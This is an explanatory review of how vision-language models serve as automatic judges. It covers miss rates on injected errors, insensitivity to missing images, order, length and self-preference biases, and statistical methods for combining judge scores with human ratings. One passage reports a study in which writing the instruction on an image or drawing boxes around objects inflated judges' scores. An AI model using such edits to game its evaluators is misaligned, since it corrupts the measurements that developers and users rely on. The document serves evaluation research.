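A judge can score a single response on its own, compare two responses, or score a response against a reference answer. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats. The table shows what the judge receives in each format and how it could find the error if a model answered "104 cm" to the growth-chart question.

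| Format | What the judge receives | How it could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | Question, image, one response | It has to read the curve itself. |
| Comparison | Question, image, two responses | The other response gives 100.5 cm, so it knows which reading to check. |
| Reference-guided scoring | Question, image, one response, reference answer | It can see that 104 cm differs from the reference. |

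Some reference-guided judges, such as LAVE's, don't see the image. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs decline unanswerable questions about videos, takes its correct answers from a physics simulator. It withholds the videos from its judges so that a judge's misreading of a video can't affect the score. All three judges agreed on 88.3% to 99.5% of responses, depending on the task and dataset. But they could all make the same mistake, so this doesn't show how often people would agree with them.

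### Known errors in good responses

For their benchmark, FOCUS, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions about images and then insert errors into its answers. It might change a 15% rise to 12%, call a Dalmatian a Labrador, or add a statue to a park. Annotators kept 1,253 altered responses with a subtle but real error. They put another 473 in a separate group for changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases.

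The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Depending on the prompt, they gave either a single verdict or separate verdicts on criteria such as clarity and visual grounding. The table shows the range across the four judges. A good judge would have a low figure for missed errors and a high figure for harmless changes.

| Format | Prompt | Errors missed | Harmless changes that did not affect the verdict |
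|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | Plain | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| Single scoring | Separate criteria | 25–38% | 26–46% |
| Comparison | Plain | 13–23% | 13–18% |
| Comparison | Separate criteria | 12–17% | 12–23% |
| Reference-guided | Plain | 15–22% | 17–26% |

The formats define a miss differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable. In single scoring, a miss means the flawed response got the same score as the original. When the judge compared the two responses, which the researchers had it do in both orders, a miss means it did not choose the original alone. In reference-guided scoring, a miss means the flawed response got a perfect score.

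Khan and colleagues conclude that comparison is the most reliable format for catching errors, but it was also the most sensitive to harmless changes. They suggest that judges asked to choose between two responses tend to prefer one even when both are equally good. However, as *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) points out, a judge can be stable simply because it defaults to one verdict, so a test needs both changes that introduce errors and harmless ones.

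The judges look worse when both columns are considered than they do on miss rates alone. Averaged over the four judges, plain single scoring gave a different score after 60% of the errors, but also after 54% of the harmless changes. Reference-guided judges withheld a perfect score from 81% of the flawed responses and 77% of the harmless variants. If the two kinds were equally common, a response that lost points would have only a 51% chance of containing an error (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.77)). The size of the deduction might separate the two kinds better. The harmless changes came from the same process as the errors, so the judges may have noticed small faults that the annotators let pass.

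When judges scored one answer at a time, using separate criteria helped them find more errors, partly because a change in any relevant score counted as a detection. They also reacted to more harmless changes. Adding only a general rubric did not help, and judges missed 37% to 48% of errors.

The reference-guided test was easier than most real uses because the reference and the flawed response were identical except for the error. When the researchers generated a new reference with different wording, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%.

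More reasoning did not reliably help either. Khan and colleagues repeated the best single-scoring and comparison set-ups with low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions about images, higher effort improved single scoring but generally made comparison worse.

Judges sometimes named an error in their explanation but did not lower the score, mostly in single scoring. Khan and colleagues used another model to find such cases in the Gemini judge's explanations. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so reading the explanations would not have revealed most of the missed errors.

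### Scoring without the right image

A more basic test is whether the score depends on the image at all. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score responses from 1 to 10, then score them again with the image blacked out or replaced by an unrelated one. If the score falls from *y* to *ŷ*, the judge's sensitivity is

(*y* − *ŷ*) / (*y* − 1),

averaged over the responses, with any rise counted as zero. A sensitivity of 1 means that the score always falls to the minimum, and 0 means that it never falls.

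| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At a sensitivity of 0.19, a response that scored 9 with the right image would still score about 7.5 if that image were replaced with a black one. GPT-5.1 is a strong model in other respects, so general ability is a poor predictor of how well a model judges.

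A judge arguably can't fairly score a response about a black image and should be able to decline. When Lee and colleagues gave three judges that option, the judges declined 7% to 26% of the time, and their overall results on the remaining cases changed little. The unrelated image is a fairer test than the black one because the response is then about the wrong picture and deserves a low score.

Here reasoning usually improved the judge, raising Claude Opus 4.5's sensitivity to a black image from 0.54 to 0.68. The result may differ from that of FOCUS because a missing picture is easier to notice than a wrong detail. Prompts that made the judge inspect the question, image and response in turn also helped, raising the overall reliability score, an average of nine test results, from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini.

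Small judge models can give high scores while citing little visual evidence. In *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), six open models rated how well generated portraits matched written descriptions. The researchers counted cases where a judge gave at least 70 points out of 100 but its explanation confirmed less than 30% of the described features, weighted by how distinctive they were. These made up 22.3% of ratings from a model with 450 million parameters and 6.0% from one with 7 billion. A short explanation doesn't prove that the judge ignored the image, but it gives readers little to check.

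Even a detailed explanation may be weak evidence of whether the judge read the picture correctly. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had three VLMs rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches. They removed all digits from the models' written reasoning and had GPT-5.4 Nano guess the ratings from that text alone. Its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the actual ratings, and 69.8% matched exactly.

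The reasoning therefore contained most of the verdict, which makes it useful for seeing what a judge valued. The judge may still have used the image, which it had when it wrote the reasoning, and the reasoning may not have produced the rating. Turning reasoning on changed the judges' correlation with human ratings by between −0.075 and +0.012, so it improved their agreement with people only slightly at best.

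The judge's creativity ratings correlated only slightly better with human ratings when it correctly identified the subject of a sketch (0.49) than when it did not (0.43). This may be reasonable for creativity, because a drawing can look original even if nobody is sure what it shows. In VQA, however, a judge that misidentifies the object will often reach the wrong verdict.

### Order, length and a model's own style

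Judges can also favour responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the early models LLaVA and CogVLM consistently chose the answer in a particular position. Researchers can detect this by repeating each comparison with the answers in reverse order.

Lee and colleagues paired responses with longer versions that had the same meaning, to separate the effect of length from that of useful detail. The five judges they tested were more biased by length than by order, and some strongly favoured the longer version.

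Testing whether a model favours its own responses is also difficult, because those responses may be better. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. They first standardised each judge's scores, so that a generally lenient judge did not look biased. They then standardised the scores each model's captions received, so that high scores for good captions did not look like favouritism. The result shows whether a judge rates a model's captions more highly than other judges do.

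All 12 models favoured their own captions, with or without human-written references. With references, the preference ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture, while most other judges scored that caption below their own averages. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other's captions, so choosing a different judge from the same family may not remove the bias.

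These figures measure how unusual a judge's scores for its own captions are, but not how many points the bias adds, so they can't show whether it would change a ranking. The study also covered only one-sentence captions, which leave more room for style than a short answer such as "100.5 cm".

Koyama and colleagues reduced the judge's preference for its own captions by using a weighted panel of five models, including GPT-4o. In the test without references, GPT-4o alone favoured its own captions by 1.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for the panel. On a set of human caption ratings, the panel matched human judgement about as well as GPT-4o did, with rank correlations of 0.564 and 0.561 respectively. However, the panel requires running five models for every score.

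Changes to an image can also raise scores. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight judges rate how well 500 generated images matched their instructions. Writing the instruction on the image raised every judge's average score. The table shows the results of two edits for indoor scenes.

| Judge | Original | Instruction written on the image | Boxes drawn around objects |
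|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.01 |

The edits also influenced the judge when it compared images. In four of five image categories, edited images beat alternatives that they had not beaten before. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes barely helped. With GPT-4.1-mini, writing the instruction on the image raised scores by 5.8% under the standard prompt and 5.3% with the warning.

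The risk is smaller in VQA, where the tested model can't edit the image. Lee and colleagues wrote the question or its keywords on images in their benchmark, and scores moved up or down by about 13% of the largest possible change. Some of that movement was noise, because the judges' scores also varied somewhat when they rated the same response again.

### How often do judges agree with people?

Researchers also use judges as reward models, whose scores guide the training of other models. Reward-model benchmarks measure how often the judge picks the response in each pair that experts preferred, so random guessing scores 50%.

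*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs on subjects including VQA, knowledge and safety. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. Judging 44% of the pairs correctly and choosing at random on the rest would give the same score on average. Most judges did particularly poorly on reasoning and safety.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks. Only one, reasoning with images, is close to VQA, while the others involve generating or editing images. GPT-4o scored 59%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 66% and 75%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 75% and 80%. People scored above 90%, but the benchmark contains only pairs on which experts strongly agreed. People agree less often on ordinary pairs, as VisionArena's experts did, so the gap between model judges and people may be smaller in everyday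 use.

Model judges are much better than string metrics at choosing good answers. In *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024), experts picked the best of three responses to each question. On VQA, a GPT-4o judge made the same choice 76.4% of the time, compared with 29.4% for BLEU and 25.0% for CIDEr. Random choice would give 33%. The published VQA percentages all correspond to fractions of 68, so the sample was probably 68 questions and the judge's margin of error about 10 points. Even so, its lead over the string metrics is too large to be chance.

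A model judge's scores can come close to a person's when the judge has a reference answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a GPT-4o judge scored descriptions of signs from 0 to 10 against reference descriptions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with one human annotator's on 49 responses, with a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.89. If the annotator's scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, predicting them from the judge's scores would typically give an error of about 1.5 points (2.5 × √(1 − 0.81²)). Errors of that size are acceptable when comparing averages over many responses, but they could change a decision to accept or reject a single response.

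### Ranking models and judging one response

The best evidence for model judges comes from rankings of whole models. GPT-4o ranked the models in CapArena almost as human voters did, though it disagreed with many individual votes. The judge in CUS-QA ranked models on image questions exactly as people did.

A simple calculation shows how an unreliable judge can produce a reliable ranking. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's on 600 of 1,000 questions, and a judge agrees with them 75% of the time whichever model they prefer. The judge then chooses A in

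0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%

of cases. With a margin of error of about 3 points, it will almost certainly rank A first, although about 250 of its verdicts are wrong. It will understate A's lead, however, which shrinks from 20 points to 10.

Now suppose the judge likes B's style. It agrees with people 65% of the time when they prefer A and 90% of the time when they prefer B. Its overall agreement is still 75%, but it chooses A in only

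0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 43%

of cases, so it ranks B first. Adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A preference for long responses, or for a model's own style, can cause this kind of error. An overall agreement rate can't rule it out, so researchers need to check agreement separately for each model they compare.

Developers sometimes check a ranking by changing the judge. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) compares a new small VLM with its strongest competitor under three judges. The absolute scores changed, but the new model led by 2.7, 2.9 and 2.8 points. The lead was stable partly because fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks, so changing the judge could not affect those scores. In *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026), two judges checked short factual answers about slides against references and gave the same system overall scores of 77.16 and 76.98. On questions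 that required combining several pieces of evidence, their scores differed by 1.4 points.

These checks make it less likely that a result depends on one judge's quirks. But two judges can give the same average while disagreeing on many answers, and judges that all favor long responses will agree on the wrong ranking. Only a comparison with human ratings can detect a bias that all the judges share.

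When a judge checks only one response, there are no other verdicts to offset its mistake. If a VLM reads a dose from a medicine bottle for a blind user, a second model could check the answer before the user acts on it. But the two formats that missed the fewest errors in FOCUS would be hard to use here. Reference-guided scoring requires the correct dose, which is what the user is trying to find out. Comparison requires a second response, and if both give the wrong dose, the judge can only choose between them. That leaves single scoring, where even the best of the four judges missed about a quarter of the errors.

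## How can automatic scores and human evaluation be combined?

An automatic judge that misses a quarter of the errors in single responses can still help evaluate a model as a whole if people rate some of the same responses. An evaluator can use the human ratings to measure how far off the judge's average score is and correct it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines instead treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times.

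### Dividing the work

Take a hospital that is choosing a VLM to read growth charts. It has four questions, and each calls for a different method.

| Question | Method | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Are the readings correct? | A program compares every answer with the accepted range | Accuracy |
| Do the readings depend on the chart? | A program repeats the test without the image, and with the curve moved | Accuracy without the image, and the share of answers that moved with the curve |
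| Is the written reasoning sound? | Paediatricians check a random sample of reasoning chains against the charts | Share of correct answers with a faulty step |
| Do staff find the responses useful? | The nurses and doctors who would use the model compare responses | Share of comparisons won |

Programs can handle the first two rows at almost no cost per answer, once people have written the questions and checked the ranges. Experts need to check the reasoning chains because judge models often miss errors in reading the image, but a sample is enough to estimate how common flaws are. At the pace of VisualProcessBench's annotators, labelling 400 chains step by step would take five to six person-days.

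Some recent benchmarks already combine two of these methods. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) describes VC-IFEval, in which GPT-4o judges whether a response follows the instructions and a second measure compares the model's outputs with and without the image. The comparison detects models that follow the instructions without using the image. But VC-IFEval merges the two measures into one score, so a model could get better at following instructions and worse at using the image and still score the same.

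### Reporting the results separately

Studies of AMIE, a medical consultation system from Google, separately rate aspects of a consultation that a single total can hide. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patient actors chatted with either AMIE or a primary care physician, without knowing which, and sent images such as skin photographs and heart tracings. The study rated the consultations from the viewpoints of patients and specialist physicians, and used separate criteria for how well AMIE or the physician had used the images. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) extends the comparison to video, with experts scoring each part of the consultation from 0 to 1.

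| | History taking | Perception and examination |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE with video | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AMIE with text | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Physicians with video | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The two versions of AMIE are equally good at taking a history and differ almost entirely in perception and examination. Averaging the two columns would also give AMIE with text and the physicians nearly the same score, about 0.63, although AMIE was better at asking questions and probably no better at examining. A clinic deciding whether to let the text version assess a rash needs to know that it scored 0.41 on perception and examination.

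The same applies to tools for blind people, where a description can be complete but too long to be useful. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) presents a judge model trained on human ratings that scores each objective separately, because the objectives can conflict. The model only predicts how people would rate a description, so it needs the same checks as any other judge.

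Vo recommends reporting a mix of automatic and human-centred measures, partly because developers can raise the score on a single metric without improving the model. For example, a captioning model can increase its word overlap with the references by writing safe sentences that name many common objects. A buyer still has to choose one model. A hospital, for example, could set a minimum for each measure, drop the models that fall below any of them, and publish the weights it uses to rank the rest. Readers with other priorities can then redo the ranking.

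### Correcting a judge with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. In model evaluation, the trusted measurements are human ratings and the predictions are a judge's verdicts. The estimate is

judge's average on the unrated responses + average of (human − judge) on the rated responses.

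The second term measures the judge's bias, and adding it removes that bias. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the rated responses are a random sample.

In a worked example, a judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 responses. People rate a random 400 of them.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 272 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 16 | 64 |

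On the sample, the judge accepts 80% of the responses and people accept 72%, and they disagree on 16%. The corrected estimate is 80% + (72% − 80%) = 72%.

Its standard error depends on how much the human-minus-judge difference varies. That difference is 1 or −1 on 16% of the sample and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This gives

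√(0.1536/400 + 0.16/9,600) = 2.0 percentage points.

The 400 human ratings alone would also give 72%, with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/400), or 2.2 points. Reaching a standard error of 2.0 points without the judge would take about 500 human ratings, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save only about 100.

The main gain comes from removing the judge's bias. The judge's score alone is 80% with a standard error of 0.4 points, which appears five times as precise but is 8 points too high. The judge also helps when the human-rated sample is unrepresentative. If the 400 responses had happened to be easy ones, and the judge had accepted 83% of them and people 75%, the human ratings alone would give an estimate of 75%. The corrected estimate would still be 80% + (75% − 83%) = 72%.

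*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by weighting the judge's verdicts from 0 to 1, depending on how well they track the human ones. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the judge improves the estimate as much as about 190 extra human labels would, instead of 100. With a large enough sample, this version is never worse than using the human labels alone.

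Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) report similar figures from real data in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. They used 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. They then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the risk rate from those and Claude's labels, repeating this 1,000 times. Depending on how they chose the 100, the combined estimate was as precise as one based on 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Its 90% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, while intervals based only on Claude's labels nearly always missed it. The conversations were text only, but the method needs only the two sets of labels, so it also applies to VLMs.

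The correction has limits that more data does not remove. It makes the judge's average match the raters', so if the raters accept confident wrong answers, the estimate will include that error. The human-rated sample also has to come from the same population of responses as the rest. Merad and colleagues say that evaluators violate this assumption more often than any other, typically by reusing earlier labels. A correction measured on last year's model may be wrong for a new one that writes longer answers.

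### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved an upper limit on the savings. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method that samples at random can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many responses the judge scores. This holds when both verdicts are simply right or wrong. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.34, so the limit is 1.5 times, or 600 labels' worth from 400.

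Their main theorem covers judges that are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model they assess. For these judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the labels can at most double in value. For example, if a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge rejects 20% of its answers, including all the wrong ones, half of the rejections are mistakes. The judge is then also right about 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.44 and the limit is 1.8. The earlier worked example falls outside the theorem, because the judge is right 84% of the time and the model only 72%, but its limit is still below two.

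High agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee that an automatic judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If raters mark 90% of a model's answers correct and a judge accepts 90% at random, the judge agrees with the raters on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The judge's estimate of the model's average accuracy is right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so they save no labels. Evaluators should report the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels as well as the agreement rate.

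In tests on two text benchmarks, the limit was below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Earlier studies that applied the correction to language models rarely gained more than 50%. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This is true of many VQA tasks with reference answers, since comparing "104 cm" with "100.5 cm" is easier than reading the value off a curve. A judge that has to read the image itself is closer to the case the theorem covers.

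Whether the judge is worth paying for depends on its price too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the share of responses that people should rate for a given budget. For accept-or-reject verdicts and the unweighted correction, it is

√( *c* × *D* / (*V* − *D*) ),

where *c* is the price of a judge's verdict divided by that of a human one, *D* is the rate of disagreement and *V* is the variance of the human verdicts. In the worked example, *D* is 0.16 and *V* is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.2016. If a human verdict costs 100 times as much as the judge's, people should rate about one response in five. For the same money, the variance of the estimate would be about 12% lower than with human ratings alone. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 20% of responses, the best policy would be to drop it and spend everything on people.

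These results concern the score of one model. To compare two models, an evaluator can have people and the judge rate both models' responses to the same questions, then apply the correction to the differences between the two models' ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences, provided the judge has scored many more responses than people have. With a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator needs about 36% fewer human labels. On six sets of machine translations, using the same inputs for both systems was generally more efficient than using different ones.

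### Choosing which responses people rate

A simple use of the judge is to make the human sample representative. The evaluator sorts the responses into groups by the judge's score, draws from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human ratings with the same proportions. In the worked example, people would rate 320 of the responses that the judge accepted and 80 of those it rejected. If they accept 85% of the one group and 20% of the other, as in the table, the estimate is

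0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20% = 72%.

Its standard error is about 1.8 points, the same as with the tuned weight. The evaluator needs no correction term because the judge is used only to select which responses people see.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that this method is hard to beat. The paper tested it on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with people rating a quarter of the items. Without groups, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher than with ten groups on the preferences, and more than twice as high for over half of the systems. With the groups in place, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Fewer groups are better when there are few labels. On one dataset, using ten groups for each of four task types spread 100 labels so thinly that 30 of the 40 groups got only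 two.

Sending people mostly the difficult responses, such as those on which two judges disagree, can help, but the average then has to be weighted by each group's share of all responses. For example, if two judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 responses, people might rate 200 disputed and 200 undisputed responses, and accept 36% of the first group and 76% of the second. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 76% = 72%, while the plain average of the 400 ratings is 56%. People still need to rate some undisputed responses, because judges often make the same mistake.

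An overconfident judge can also cause human labels to be poorly allocated. When Liu and colleagues gave more labels to the groups where the judge's scores suggested uncertainty, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half, but rose by 72% for another. The judge had given that system's top group scores close to 1, so the rule cut the group's human labels from 25 to 5, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers. Sampling in proportion to group size is therefore safer unless earlier ratings show that the judge's confidence is reliable.

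An evaluator who wants separate results by difficulty or subject needs enough labels in each group, and Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 for the usual confidence intervals. Their test had only about 20 labels for each of five subjects, and the overall intervals were still reliable, so 50 per group is a somewhat conservative minimum for overall results.

### How many votes does a preference test need?

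Preference tests need more ratings than many developers expect. Suppose people really prefer model A to model B in a share *p* of comparisons. For an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes has to be about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

For a win rate of 55%, this is about 780. For 90% power, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the approximation 2.63 / (*p* − 0.5)².

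| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 260 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 66 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm it. A lead of 14 points, the gap between first and fourth place on Arena's vision leaderboard in March 2026, would take nearly 5,000 direct comparisons to confirm. These figures leave out ties, so if a fifth of voters choose neither response, the 780 votes become 975.

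A small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. If 200 people vote and 104 choose model A, its win rate is 52%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 59%. Lee recommends reporting such a result as underpowered, meaning the study had too few votes to detect a difference of that size.

Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many the full study needs. In one example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs about 730 votes. But the pilot's 95% interval is about 42% to 70%, so the requirement could be anywhere from 66 votes to many thousands. A pilot can show that a lead is large enough to need few votes, but it can't measure a small lead, so developers should instead decide in advance what lead would matter to them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of planning for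 automatic benchmarks, to work out how many questions to commission.

Choosing which questions to ask is of limited help. Lee proves that when all types of question are about equally informative, no way of distributing votes among them does substantially better than following their natural proportions. A narrower set of questions can make differences easier to detect, but the results apply less to everyday use.

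### Designing the human study

The choice of raters depends on what they are rating. A physician must check a diagnosis, but only a model's intended users can say which responses they prefer. A hospital's nurses may want a short answer with the percentile, while parents may want an explanation. If both groups will use the model, the hospital should report their preferences separately, because averaging them could favor a response that suits neither.

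Raters should not know which model wrote a response, and a program should randomly choose which response appears on the left. Raters also should not see the judge's verdict. In the worked example, the judge wrongly accepted 48 responses. If seeing its verdicts persuaded raters to accept half of those, the corrected estimate would rise from 72% to 78%, and most of the judge's bias would go unnoticed.

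Several people should rate part of the sample so that the study can report how often they agree, but having several people rate every response is usually wasteful. With 600 ratings, an evaluator can collect three ratings for each of 200 responses or one for each of 600. Random rating errors average out equally well in both designs, but the larger set of responses better represents the model's performance. Three raters per response make more sense when the evaluator needs a reliable verdict on each one, for instance to build a set of reference answers.

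Researchers should break down a judge's agreement with humans by category. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify whether a VLM's output came from the image, the text or neither, and had people repeat the task on 100 random outputs. The judge agreed with them on 88, which the researchers considered high enough. But the published counts imply that people chose "neither" for 13 outputs and that the judge agreed on only 2, because it tended to credit very brief answers that were merely on topic. Using this judge alone would put the share of "neither" outputs at 2% instead of 13%. The 100 human labels are enough to reveal this problem and correct the average.

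A formal test can help decide whether a model judge can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each human rater in turn, by how well each matches the remaining raters. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if, with that allowance, it significantly beats at least half of the raters. The test requires all raters to label the same items, which is rare in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings per item and replacing one with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human groups. About 100 items are often enough.

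Passing such a test shows that the judge behaves like a typical rater on those items. To rank models, an evaluator still has to check the judge's agreement with human raters separately for each model.

### Is human evaluation too slow, costly and noisy?

Human evaluation often takes less time than one might expect. At the average pace of CapArena's annotators, 780 votes would take about 31 hours, which ten people could finish in a day. Expert time is harder to find, and it costs more. Merad and colleagues put a single expert review in medicine, law or finance at several dollars, compared with cents for an automatic judge's verdict. At $10 each, 400 reviews would cost $4,000, which is affordable for a hospital choosing a system but not for a developer who wants to test every small change.

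Recruiting people also takes time, and a developer may want a first result on the day of release. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses earlier human votes to provide one. For each older model on Arena, the researchers compared its human win rate with the one that an automatic rater produced. The gaps show how wrong the automatic rater tends to be, so the researchers used them to put an interval around its result for a new model. Human votes can then replace the estimate as they arrive. The method assumes that the automatic rater misjudges the new model in a similar way to the older ones, which may fail if the new model's style is new.

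Disagreement between raters is a fair objection to relying on any single rating. In an average over hundreds of responses, it mostly widens the confidence interval, where readers can see it. Some disagreement is also useful to developers. If half of the nurses prefer a short answer and half prefer a long one, the vote is tied, but the developer learns that it should offer both.

Human studies are hard to repeat exactly because the raters change, and scores from judge models have a similar problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, scored fixed responses with several versions of two families of judge models and found that the results changed when only the judge was different. Newer or larger judges were not reliably better. Of the upgrades between neighbouring versions, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family brought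 a robust gain. If a company withdraws a judge model, nobody can rerun the evaluation. Publishing the responses, instructions and individual ratings lets others check either kind of study.

### When automatic scoring is enough

Running the automatic tests first can make a human study unnecessary. If the hospital needs 95% of readings to be within the accepted range and only 60% of a model's readings are, the hospital can reject the model without asking the nurses what they think of its explanations.

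Automatic scores are also suitable for frequent checks during development. Two versions of the same model usually write in a similar style, so a judge's bias affects both about equally and largely cancels out. If training has made the responses longer or more confident, the bias no longer cancels out in this way, and a new human sample is worthwhile. Frequent checks also increase the risk of false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Merad and colleagues describe intervals that remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

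If the judge's agreement with people is already known for both models, a large enough lead can determine which model ranks higher without further human ratings. When the judge agrees with people on 95% of each model's responses, its average score for each model is at most 5 points too high or too low. People would therefore also prefer a model that leads by more than 10 points on the judge's scores, apart from sampling error. With the 84% agreement in the worked example, the lead would have to exceed 32 points.
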